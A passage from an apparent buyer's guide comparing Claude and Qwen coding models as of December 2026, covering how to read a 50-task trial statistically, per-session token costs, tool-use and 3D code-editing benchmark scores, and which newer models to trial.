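The comparison depends on the tasks that only one model solves. In a hypothetical test of 50 tasks with one attempt each, both models might solve 24 and neither 11, while Qwen3.6-Plus alone solves six and Sonnet alone solves nine. Sonnet's total would be higher, at 33 against 30, but two equally good models would split those 15 tasks at least this unevenly about 60 percent of the time. They would split them three to 12 or more unevenly only about 3.5 percent of the time, so a split of three to 12 in Sonnet's favor would be a good reason to prefer it.

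For most teams, a 50-task trial is therefore good for spotting a large difference in quality and for measuring costs. If the success rates are close, teams can choose the model with the lower cost per accepted change.

### What a buyer would consider now

Both models are old by the standards of December 2026. When Sonnet 4.6 was released, Epoch AI ranked it fourth among the 160 models it was tracking. Sonnet 4.6 now ranks 55th of 242.

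Sonnet 4.6 also has a cheaper successor. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes the new model as a substantial improvement in reasoning, tool use and coding. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic had planned to raise these prices to Sonnet 4.6's level in September 2026, but in August it made them permanent. New customers therefore have little reason to choose Sonnet 4.6.

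Here is the same session of 10 million input and 100,000 output tokens at newer prices, without caching or surcharges for long prompts:

| Model | Input / output per million tokens | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | $31.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $21.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2 / $6 | $20.60 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus on OpenRouter | $0.325 / $1.95 | $3.45 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 1 / 3 yuan | About $1.50 |

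The price of Qwen3.8-Max comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. At that price, the larger model costs almost the same as Sonnet 5 for work that is mostly input. The price of Qwen3.8-Flash is the launch price from OODAloop's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs*, and Alibaba's Beijing price has since fallen a little further.

Scale AI's MCP-Atlas leaderboard compares newer Qwen and Claude models on tool use under the same conditions. The large Qwen3.8 model scores 84.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 scores 85.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.2. Qwen3.8 is within 3 points of both Claude models, and all three are far ahead of Sonnet 4.6, which scores 69.5.

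*3DCodeEdit* tests models on editing 3D objects written as code. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that a team can run on its own hardware, succeeded on 29.9 percent of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 53.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 69.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The main comparison did not include Qwen3.8-Max.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 (released in late September) and Qwen4-Max would be sensible candidates for difficult work in a new trial in December 2026. Where price matters most, Qwen3.7-Plus is the natural replacement for Qwen3.6-Plus, since it accepts images and costs no more. Qwen3.8-Flash is cheaper still, but a team that works from screenshots should first check that the model can read them. A team already using Qwen3.6-Plus could use it as the trial's baseline and switch only if a newer model lowers the cost per accepted change.
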